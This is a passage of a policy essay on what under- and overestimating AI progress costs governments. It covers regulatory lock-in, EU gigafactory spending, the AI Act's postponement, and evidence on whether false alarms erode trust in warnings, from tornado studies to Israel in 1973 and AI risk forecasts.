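These times are on the short side. The UK AI Security Institute already had experienced testers when it built Zero Energy, and a government without such an institute would first have to recruit them. The table also leaves out the months or years that officials spent deciding to act.

If the lag holds, open-weight models will become able to solve a range like Zero Energy between March and June 2027. But the lag may not hold, and the AI Security Institute warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but the audits would still come too late unless the lag exceeded a year and a half.

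### Institutions that become hard to replace

An underestimate can also do harm after the forecaster has corrected it. Suppose a legislature expects AI to improve slowly and therefore gives a small agency light duties and a small budget. Companies hire compliance staff and design their procedures around those duties. Next year's budget starts from this year's, and other legislatures copy the text of the law. If AI then improves faster than expected, legislators have to change an arrangement that companies have paid for and officials know how to run. That may take longer than building a new one would have, in which case the early mistake has made P longer for every later decision.

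An early regulatory model can spread quickly among American states. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework, even without federal action. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so any weakness the laws share affects a large part of the industry. In Illinois, auditors will apply standards that the developers write. If a developer sets its standard too low because it underestimates its own models, an audit can still find full compliance.

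But Illinois also provides evidence against lock-in. Its legislators copied much from California and New York and still added audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Illinois had no earlier frontier law to replace, though, so a better test would be whether companies or agencies resist a state's attempt to strengthen its own law after a surprise because they have already invested in the old rules.

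UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued at the launch of the scientific panel's report in July 2026 that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have (UN, 2026). The panel warned that the chance to write common rules may not last long, and said that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). These concerns are a plausible reason to act soon, but the concentration of computing power has causes other than bad forecasts. A government could predict AI progress perfectly and still have little influence over companies in another country.

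Of the three harms, lock-in has the least direct evidence. Overestimation can also cause it, since rules that legislators write too early may be just as hard to replace.

### Estimating errors and failures to act

A government may be unprepared for an AI capability because someone underestimated it, or because officials were slow to act on a timely warning. People often assume the first. To tell the two apart, one can ask how long the government would have been unprepared if the estimate had been right and everything else had stayed the same.

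Suppose a ministry takes six months to start preparing for a new AI capability and another 18 to finish. If a low estimate gives it four months' warning, it will be unprepared for 20 months after the capability arrives. A correct estimate would have given it 12 months' warning and left it unprepared for 12, so underestimation accounts for eight of the 20 months. The effect could be larger, because a nearer date might also have persuaded ministers to start sooner.

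The UN panel's findings are mostly about slow preparation. In the press release for its first report (UN, 2026), the panel warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio adds that AI capabilities are outpacing governments' ability to adapt. Both statements could apply even to governments with excellent forecasts. If adapting takes three years and credible warning is possible only one year ahead, better forecasting within that year won't close the gap. Guterres went further at the launch, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." On that view, governments that are unprepared from now on will have failed to act on what they knew.

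In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to remain involved. It also warned that "Technical surprise is likely." The Zero Energy results suggest that the NCSC's estimate was too low, since two models broke into a hardened network from start to finish without human help. The results are inconclusive, because a simulation without defenders is easier than a real attack. "Unlikely" also means roughly 25 to 35% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use, so the NCSC may have been unlucky.

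The document also contained a forecast that has held up well. The NCSC thought it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would help attackers exploit known weaknesses, increasing attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In November 2026 the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So the damage so far has come through the route the agency predicted and has had little to do with its probable underestimate of automated attacks.

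Organisations had about 16 months between that forecast and the rise in attacks, which is longer than installing security fixes should take. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed weaknesses "that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He also said that "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). This failure to act began long before anyone had to forecast what AI could do.

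The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a more urgent joint warning on 22 June 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The agencies said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, not years. An organisation that ignored the 2025 assessment and began work only after this warning had about three months before attacks started to rise, which is enough time to install overdue fixes but probably not to replace old equipment.

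Even defenders who acted at once faced a disadvantage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, defenders need more warning than attackers to make use of the same capability, and an underestimate that delays both sides equally will harm defenders more.

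A sharper estimate in 2025 might still have helped by persuading more organisations to start. Software makers released security fixes at record rates in the months after the June warning, as one would expect if they took it seriously. But AI was also helping them find more flaws to fix, so it is hard to tell from those rates how much the warning itself changed what they did.

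## What overestimation costs

A government that overestimates AI progress spends money it could have used elsewhere, and it may write rules for systems that turn out quite different from what it expected. It may also lose credibility, which can make people slower to respond to its next warning.

### Opportunity cost in a public budget

The opportunity cost of a public purchase is what the money would have achieved in its best other use. A ministry that spends €600 million on a computing cluster can't spend the same money on overdue security fixes in hospitals. If the AI that justified the cluster arrives three years later than expected, the hospitals will have gone without those fixes for no benefit.

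Suppose chips make up €400 million of the price and lose 30% of their value each year, while the building and its grid connection make up €200 million and lose 5%. After three idle years, the purchase is worth about €309 million. If the ministry had waited and earned 4% interest, it would have €675 million. Buying three years early therefore costs about €366 million, or roughly €10 million a month, though renting the chips to other users would recover some of this.

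Hiring a team of testers too early wastes much less than having the cluster ready too early. If the team costs €2 million a month and half of its work is useful for checking existing models, the waste is €1 million a month. If being late costs €40 million a month in either case, the ratio of late to early costs is about 4 to 1 for the cluster and 40 to 1 for the testers. In the 36-month example, the quantile rule would have the cluster ready around month 22 and the testers around month 11, so the same forecast can justify hiring people almost a year before buying chips.

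Sarma and colleagues likewise think that technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress are worth investing in whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Investment in power supply is less clearly worthwhile. Factories and homes can use a new power line that a data centre leaves unused, but only if the line runs where they need it and the data centre gives up its claim to the capacity. In a study reported by Euronews (2026), the think tank Interface warns that Europe's AI sites could become stranded assets and criticises building very large facilities that don't use the power they have contracted for.

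### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" is based partly on a forecast of AI capabilities. According to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the next generation of leading models should bring "a leap in capabilities" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. To train such models, the Commission proposed up to five sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, and hoped to raise €20 billion for them. The best-equipped of its existing AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 processors.

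A month later, in May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen connected a similar forecast to the EU's budget. She recalled in a speech that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, 2025). More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement and accused her of promoting companies' hype (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). Shrishak and Birhane reported that their request had more than 200 signatures by November and argued that the Commission's plan turns the same speculation into policy (*AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

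Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score, but after the FrontierMath and Zero Energy results of 2026, it is no longer good evidence that the Commission overestimated capability growth.

By the time bidding opened in July 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites and about €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the public share at about €10 billion and the expected private share at €20 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction directly. The EU can promise up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must promise at least as much. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4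 billion depends on its next budget.

This arrangement limits what taxpayers can lose. If a consortium never finishes its site, governments have no computing time to pay for. If it does finish but few customers come, governments will have bought time they may not need, but private investors will bear most of the loss. Officials can also cut the later €4 billion if AI progress disappoints.

The timetable creates a different problem. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU is expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites are expected to begin operating within 18 months, around the second half of 2028. If von der Leyen was right about 2026, the gigafactories will open about two years too late for the generation of models she had in mind.

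Most critics focus on who will use the sites. *Built for Purpose?*, a Bertelsmann Stiftung policy brief prepared with Interface, argues that the plan gives too much weight to Europe's past shortage of computing power and overlooks demand. Science|Business reports that Julia Hess, who co-wrote the brief, called the goal of training leading models at the gigafactories "never very realistic", and that Interface believes no big European AI company is ready to do it. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, examine whether the locations and hardware suit the kind of AI that Europeans are likely to deploy.

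Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids is less serious than it sounds, because the original deadline was 12 November and bidders had little reason to submit three weeks early.

All of these objections could hold even if AI improves as fast as the Commission expects, since American and Chinese companies could still train the leading models elsewhere. The plan could also be justified if progress is slow, because the EU wants to depend less on American companies for computing (DW, 2026). If the sites are half empty in 2030, a mistaken capability forecast will therefore be only one of several possible explanations.

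The opportunity cost is easier to identify. CEPA, a Washington think tank, suggests that Europe might do better by increasing demand for AI products, since only 13% of European companies say AI is core to their business, compared with 49% in the United States. Spending that helps companies use current AI brings some benefit even if AI stops improving. But such spending would do little for a government whose main worry is that another country could cut off its computing power.

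### The fall in AI shares

Private investors have bet far more on AI than the EU has. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. AI shares then fell steeply in the autumn of 2026, and investors may have overestimated what AI could do.

The reported reasons for the fall in technology shares on 5 November 2026 were mostly unrelated to AI capability growth. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity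 expected in 2028 at risk. Interest rates had also risen since late summer, which made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow, and investors were already unsure whether the spending would pay off. Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026) adds that some critics thought AI shares were too expensive.

A share price can fall a long way without any change in what people expect AI to do. Suppose investors expect a company to pay them $10 a share next year, and expect that payment to grow by 4% a year forever. If they require a return of 8%, the share is worth

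10 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $250

A hypothetical share in a data centre project is worth $250 when investors require an 8% return. If interest rates rise and they require 9%, it is worth $200, a fifth less. If construction delays push every payment back a year, the share loses about 7% of its value at the original 8% return, even if the finished data centres are as useful as investors had hoped.

Capability tests from the same month show no sign of disappointing progress. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range between the early November sell-off and another later in the month. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Croucher reports that the Nasdaq still fell 10% that week. Faster progress could even lower some AI share prices, because more efficient models might do the same work with fewer chips and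 data centres.

The fall is still some evidence that investors overestimated capability, though weak, because doubts about returns are partly doubts about whether AI can do work that customers will pay for. Suppose an analyst put the chance of an overestimate at 30% before the fall. The analyst also thinks a fall this large had a 60% chance of happening if investors had overestimated capability, and a 50% chance if they hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the fall should raise the analyst's estimate from 30% to only 34%. Widespread cancellations by customers whose AI systems had failed at the job would justify a much larger increase.

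Investors may have misjudged when demand for AI will arrive. According to Croucher, the European Central Bank warns that a boom built on debt can waste capital even if AI transforms the economy. American telecommunications companies built too many networks in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt before demand caught up. Those networks eventually found users. But optical fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a company that builds a data centre too early may have little left to sell when customers arrive.

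### How early rules do harm

Most of the cost of writing rules too early falls on people outside the government, so it doesn't appear in the government's accounts the way premature spending does.

Legislators may choose the wrong definition of a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, treating computation as a proxy for capability. This rule burdens harmless products if models of that size turn out less dangerous than legislators feared, and it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The Commission can change the threshold, but companies will have planned their models around the old one.

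Early rules can also help the largest companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If documenting a system takes €300,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €3 million, but 0.01% for one with €3 billion. The large company may gain from a rule it dislikes if smaller competitors leave the market.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, but a developer can do neither once it has released an open model. A law requiring developers to monitor users would therefore effectively ban open models. If legislators passed such a law because they overestimated the danger, the public would lose those models for no benefit.

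Rules against dangerous uses of AI can also hinder defenders. A security team may need an AI system to write a working attack to find out whether a weakness in a hospital's network is serious. A law that bars companies from offering this service would stop the security team but not a criminal using an illegal copy of the system, which would add to the disadvantage that Dave Chismon described. How much harm the law prevented would depend on how many attackers relied on the legal service, which depends partly on how good the alternatives are.

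### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act is the best-known law that critics call premature. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, which works for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a chatbot that can do hundreds of things. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. If the first draft misjudged AI, the mistake was closer to underestimation, because the draft left out a kind of system that was about to become very important.

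The EU AI Act's "high-risk" rules cover uses such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law.

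CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the proposed delay, the rules for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards or guidelines were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The rules would have begun on 1 July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed this on 1 January, or on 2 December if it had waited until September. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that this left businesses without a fixed start date.

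Legislators settled on fixed dates instead. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. The duties remain, and FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* points out that companies still have to list their AI systems and work out which rules apply to them.

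Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained the delay by saying that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be ready first, according to *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The official reason had nothing to do with slower AI progress. OneTrust's *EU Digital Omnibus proposes delay of AI compliance deadlines* adds that many member states still had no working supervisory authority, and that businesses said they had no practical way to meet the 2026 deadline. OneTrust has a commercial interest because it sells compliance software, but its account agrees with Virkkunen's.

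EU legislators overestimated how fast people would write technical standards, so they set the deadline too early for the institutions that had to carry it out. Companies were already using AI to screen CVs in 2021, so legislators didn't need an ambitious forecast of AI to worry about it. The rules for general-purpose models depend much more on beliefs about future capability, and they began to apply in August 2025, before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

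The mistake still hurt companies that prepared for August 2026. They paid for advice that they could have bought later, perhaps with finished standards to work from, while competitors that ignored the deadline saved money. The delay also hurts job applicants and borrowers, who must wait another 16 months for the protection that the Act promised them.

### Counting products that nobody built

Nobody can yet measure the full cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules, because they don't apply until December 2027. CADE reports the Commission's estimate that its proposed changes could save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. But this figure covers a wider package that includes data-sharing contracts and digital "Business Wallets", so it doesn't isolate the cost of the AI Act. It is also a forecast from the institution that proposed the changes.

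A useful study would have to separate what the law requires from what companies would do anyway. Suppose a company spends €200,000 testing and documenting its CV-screening software, but would have spent €120,000 without the law to satisfy its customers. The law costs it the other €80,000. A company that wants the law repealed has a reason to report the full €200,000, and an official who wants to keep the law has a reason to assume that customers would have demanded nearly all of the work, so it matters who pays for such a study and whether its method is public.

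Lawyers' bills leave a record. But if a founder reads the law and decides to start a different company, there is no invoice or bankruptcy to count, and the founder may never mention the decision. A ministry that adds up reported costs will miss this loss. The people who would have bought the product won't complain, because they don't know about it.

The lack of a record also makes the loss easy to exaggerate. A lobbyist can claim that a law stopped a thousand companies from being started, and nobody can produce a list to prove otherwise. Some of those companies would have failed anyway. Others would have sold products that treated people unfairly, which the law is meant to prevent.

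Comparing the EU with similar countries that don't have such rules can narrow the range of plausible claims about the rules' effect. Suppose founders started 100 CV-screening companies in the EU in the year before the rules applied and 80 in the year after. If the number fell by only 10% in the other countries, the EU could have expected about 90 without the rules, so the rules might account for ten of the drop of 20. The postponement gives researchers until December 2027 to collect the "before" figures, although some founders will already have changed their plans because they know the rules are coming.

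## False alarms and lost credibility

Some of the harm from an overestimate comes later, when the forecaster issues another warning. If a ministry tells hospitals to prepare for automated attacks and no attacks come, they may prepare less after its next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. This is a concern for an office that forecasts early because late forecasts do more harm, since most of its predicted dates will pass before the capability arrives.

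### When a warning is worth issuing

Suppose an agency thinks there is a probability p that criminals will use a new AI model against a group of hospitals this year. Precautions would cost €1 million (C) and prevent a loss of €10 million (L). The hospitals' expected cost is pL if the agency stays silent, and C if it warns them and they take the precautions. The agency should therefore warn when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In this example, the threshold is 10%.

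Like the quantile rule for readiness dates, this rule produces many errors of the less harmful kind. If the agency issued many warnings when the probability was just over 10%, nearly nine in ten would be false alarms, even though every probability was correct.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. But the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms, so they evidently won't tolerate anything close to nine false alarms in every ten cries. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

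### When people stop complying

The ordinary rule assumes that people obey every warning. Roulston and Smith drop this assumption. Let w be the warning threshold, c the cost-loss ratio, and q the probability that people act on a warning. Suppose also that the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average cost, as a share of L, is then

J = 1/2 + q[c(1 − w) − (1 − w²)/2]

The 1/2 is what people would lose on average if they never took precautions. Whenever they obey a warning, they lose c instead of an expected p, and the term in square brackets adds up this difference over all values of p between w and 1.

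If q is fixed, the slope of J as the threshold rises is q(w − c). The cost is lowest when w equals c, which is the ordinary rule. But a lower threshold also means more false alarms. With evenly spread probabilities, the share of warnings that prove false is (1 − w)/2, or 45% at a threshold of 10%. The simplest way to make compliance fall as false alarms rise is to set q equal to w, which gives

J = 1/2 + cw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2

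The slope is now 3w²/2 − 2cw + c − 1/2. Setting it to zero and taking the positive root gives the best threshold:

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3

For the hospitals, c is 0.1, and the best threshold rises from 10% to about 59%. The cost-loss ratio now has little effect on the threshold, which is 58% for a ratio of 1% and 67% for a ratio of 50%. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

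In the hospital example, raising the threshold to 59% cuts the average cost from €4.6 million to €3.3 million. If the hospitals always obeyed, the agency could keep its threshold at 10% and the cost would be €0.95 million. Persuading people to accept false alarms would therefore save much more than avoiding them.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the forecaster's probabilities are reliable, everyone faces the same costs, and the precautions prevent the whole loss. Setting q equal to w is a convenience, and Roulston and Smith say the true relationship is poorly understood. They add that people may respond mainly to recent false alarms or copy their neighbours.

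An even spread of probabilities is also unrealistic for rare events, so the paper tries a distribution in which most forecasts are low. It sets q equal to w raised to a power λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, a threshold of about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half if confident forecasts are common and people are slightly intolerant of false alarms. If confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because people act only when the forecaster is almost certain, which almost never happens.

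That last case is probably the closest to warnings of an AI catastrophe. If officials ignore any warning that isn't nearly certain, a forecaster gains very little by holding back weaker ones.

### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornado researchers have plenty of data on whether people stop listening.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were between 12% and 29% higher and its expected injuries between 14% and 32% higher, other things being equal. But longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so they concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce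 casualties by trading one for the other. Forecasters have since made such a trade anyway. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, by 2017 they had raised their warning threshold and were issuing fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied whether people ignored warnings, which casualty figures can't show. They interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and women and older people were overrepresented.

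Nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. The number of false alarms people thought they had experienced also did not predict how they responded to warnings. If false alarms make people stop trusting warnings, we would expect people to notice them. Perhaps the counties differed in some other way. For example, weaker storms may have given people in some counties less reason to take shelter.

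*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found nearly the opposite in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, but it was about 87%. Their main feeling after a false alarm was relief, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

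People who take warnings seriously have more reason to remember the false ones, which may explain the positive link between perceived false alarms and action. The null result for actual false alarms is also weaker than the sample size suggests. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and most of the others lived in counties where the rate was nearly as high. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about how people would behave if false alarms were uncommon.

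### Experiments

An experimenter can decide at random who gets the false alarms, which removes the problem of differences between counties.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students ran a company that had to keep roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. A computer advised them when to salt. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), students followed the advice less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. Lowering the rate slightly below 64% made no significant difference, and lowering it further made decisions worse, presumably because the computer then missed too many frosts. Telling students the probability of frost improved both compliance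 and decisions.

Lim and colleagues list this experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, while Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, list it as evidence for one. Both readings have some support, because adding false alarms did harm but removing a few didn't help.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether the form of a warning matters. In eight treatments of 30 people, each person played 100 rounds of a game, and in each round either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. In half of the treatments the cost was 75 tokens, so players who knew only that the loss happened half the time usually took the risk. Forecasts were most useful when they gave these players reason to pay. In those rounds, players who saw the probability of a loss made the better choice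 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who saw only a recommendation. When the cost was 25 tokens, forecasts were most useful when they favoured taking the risk, and the figures for those rounds were 94% and 68%.

Each wrong forecast made players less willing to follow later advice that went against their usual choice. This effect was more than 50% larger for players who saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok think a recommendation without a probability implies a certainty the forecaster doesn't have, so each failure damages trust more. In a follow-up with 118 people, they explained to some players how they worked out the recommendations, but this was no substitute for giving the probability. Recommendations did work better when they told players to do what most would have done anyway.

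The largest of these experiments found that false alarms had a small effect. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,000 people in the UK, who said in each of ten rounds how much they would pay to insure 500 points against extreme weather. For the first nine rounds, some saw accurate forecasts and others saw forecasts that exaggerated the risk, so that more than half of their warnings were false. When a warning came in the tenth round, those who had seen exaggerated forecasts offered 305 points on average, and those who had seen accurate ones offered 330. Both groups still offered more when the stated probability was higher, and that probability affected their offers more than past false alarms did.

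The same experiment included a group whose forecasts missed many extreme seasons. Its members offered more for protection than the first group did, with or without a warning. Losing faith in a forecaster who underestimates danger may therefore make people more cautious, at least when they pay for their own protection and can lose no more than £5.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, the two tornado surveys relied on what people said they had done, and the experiments recorded choices with small sums at stake. The surveys and the casualty study also can't separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places because, as Hembach-Stunden and colleagues explain, where people live is related to both the forecasts they receive and the dangers they face.

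The experiments are better evidence that false alarms reduce compliance than of how much they reduce it, because a student who loses a few tokens has little reason to resent the forecaster.

Part of the disagreement may be about why people think the alarm was false. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that failed to develop, but 35% described it as a warning without good cause, and a few said that forecasters had lied. The second group seems to have more reason to ignore the next warning. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes from research in several fields that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes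 that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, but it too recommends openness to limit the damage. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a study of volcano warnings, argues that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions.

Evidence from recent events is also mixed. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people conducted soon afterwards. Most were still willing to follow such alerts, although they were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. In Carnation, Washington, a siren has gone off by mistake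 so often that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether it was real. One false alarm seems to do little harm to a system that people want, but repeated ones can do more.

### Israel in 1973

How governments respond to false alarms is more relevant to AI forecasting than how people respond to storm warnings. Israel before the Yom Kippur War is the best-known case of a government that may have suffered from the cry-wolf effect.

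In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the warnings more seriously. He put the army on alert and called up some reserves, at a cost commonly estimated at $10 million or more. No attack came. In the autumn, Egypt and Syria massed troops on the borders, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. The government did not order a full mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before both countries attacked. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

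The false alarm in May may have made Israel's leaders unwilling to pay for another mobilisation. It could also be that Zeira's opinion carried more weight in October because he had been right in May when others were worried. If so, the leaders had learned to trust a forecaster too much, which is nearly the reverse of the villagers' mistake.

The false alarm in May may also have had little to do with Israel's failure to expect the war. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts much of the blame on Zeira and a few other officers, who were committed to the theory that Egypt would not go to war before it had better long-range weapons. Bar-Joseph also argues that Zeira misled his superiors about whether a special intelligence source was in use. Both could have happened without the alarm in May.

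The alarm may not have been false. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later said that he had considered attacking in May but postponed the attack for diplomatic reasons. If so, the people who raised the alarm had read his intentions fairly well, and they lost credibility because he changed his mind.

A low probability of war was a poor reason not to mobilise. If mobilising cost $10 million and would have saved Israel $1 billion in the event of war, the cost-loss rule would have justified it at any probability of war above 1%. So even if Zeira's estimate was defensible, it didn't settle what the government should do.

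### AI warnings accused of being false alarms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and said it would not release the full version because it was concerned about malicious uses, such as fake news articles. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Journalists reduced this to headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

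If OpenAI's warning was that GPT-2 would do serious harm, it was a false alarm. But OpenAI's caveats made the warning much weaker than most people remember, and critics who cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies exaggerate are mostly responding to the headlines rather than to what OpenAI said. The precaution delayed the release of one model by only nine months, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it.

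The worry about false alarms became more pressing in 2023, after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That June, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies such risks, published an essay called "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage". He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. If so, he argued, the alarm of 2023 could look silly by 2028, just as the danger was becoming acute, and leaders who had staked their reputations on it would be harder to persuade a second time.

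Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that short timelines might be right and that governments might need all the extra time, and does not conclude that the signatories should have kept quiet. The essay's argument depends on a forecast about AI and a forecast about how leaders will react, and the tornado research only weakly supports the second.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a year in its title, which makes it easier to attack. When Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, moved his forecast later, critics took this as an admission that the scenario was wrong. Some of them exaggerated the change by confusing his most likely year with his median. But a warning becomes a false alarm only if the period it covers ends without the event, and 2027 has not begun. If critics count every revision as a false alarm, forecasters will have a reason to hide it when they change their minds.

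The authors still share some responsibility for the confusion. Most people who hear of a scenario called *AI 2027* will assume that it predicts something for 2027, whatever probabilities its authors give elsewhere. If the year passes without anything like the events described, pointing to a footnote about medians probably won't preserve much of the authors' credibility with those people.

### Can a 5% risk be wrong?

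When accused of raising a false alarm, people who warn of AI catastrophe often reply that they never said it would happen. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, so a decade without one doesn't refute the forecast.

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that there is a 5% risk of a disaster. The minister thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a good forecaster, in which case the estimate is right, or an alarmist, in which case the true risk is 0.1%. If no disaster happens, the chance that the adviser is a good forecaster falls only from 50% to 49%. If the adviser had put the risk at 90%, it would fall to 9%. A minister who loses all trust in an adviser because a 5% risk didn't happen is therefore making a mistake.

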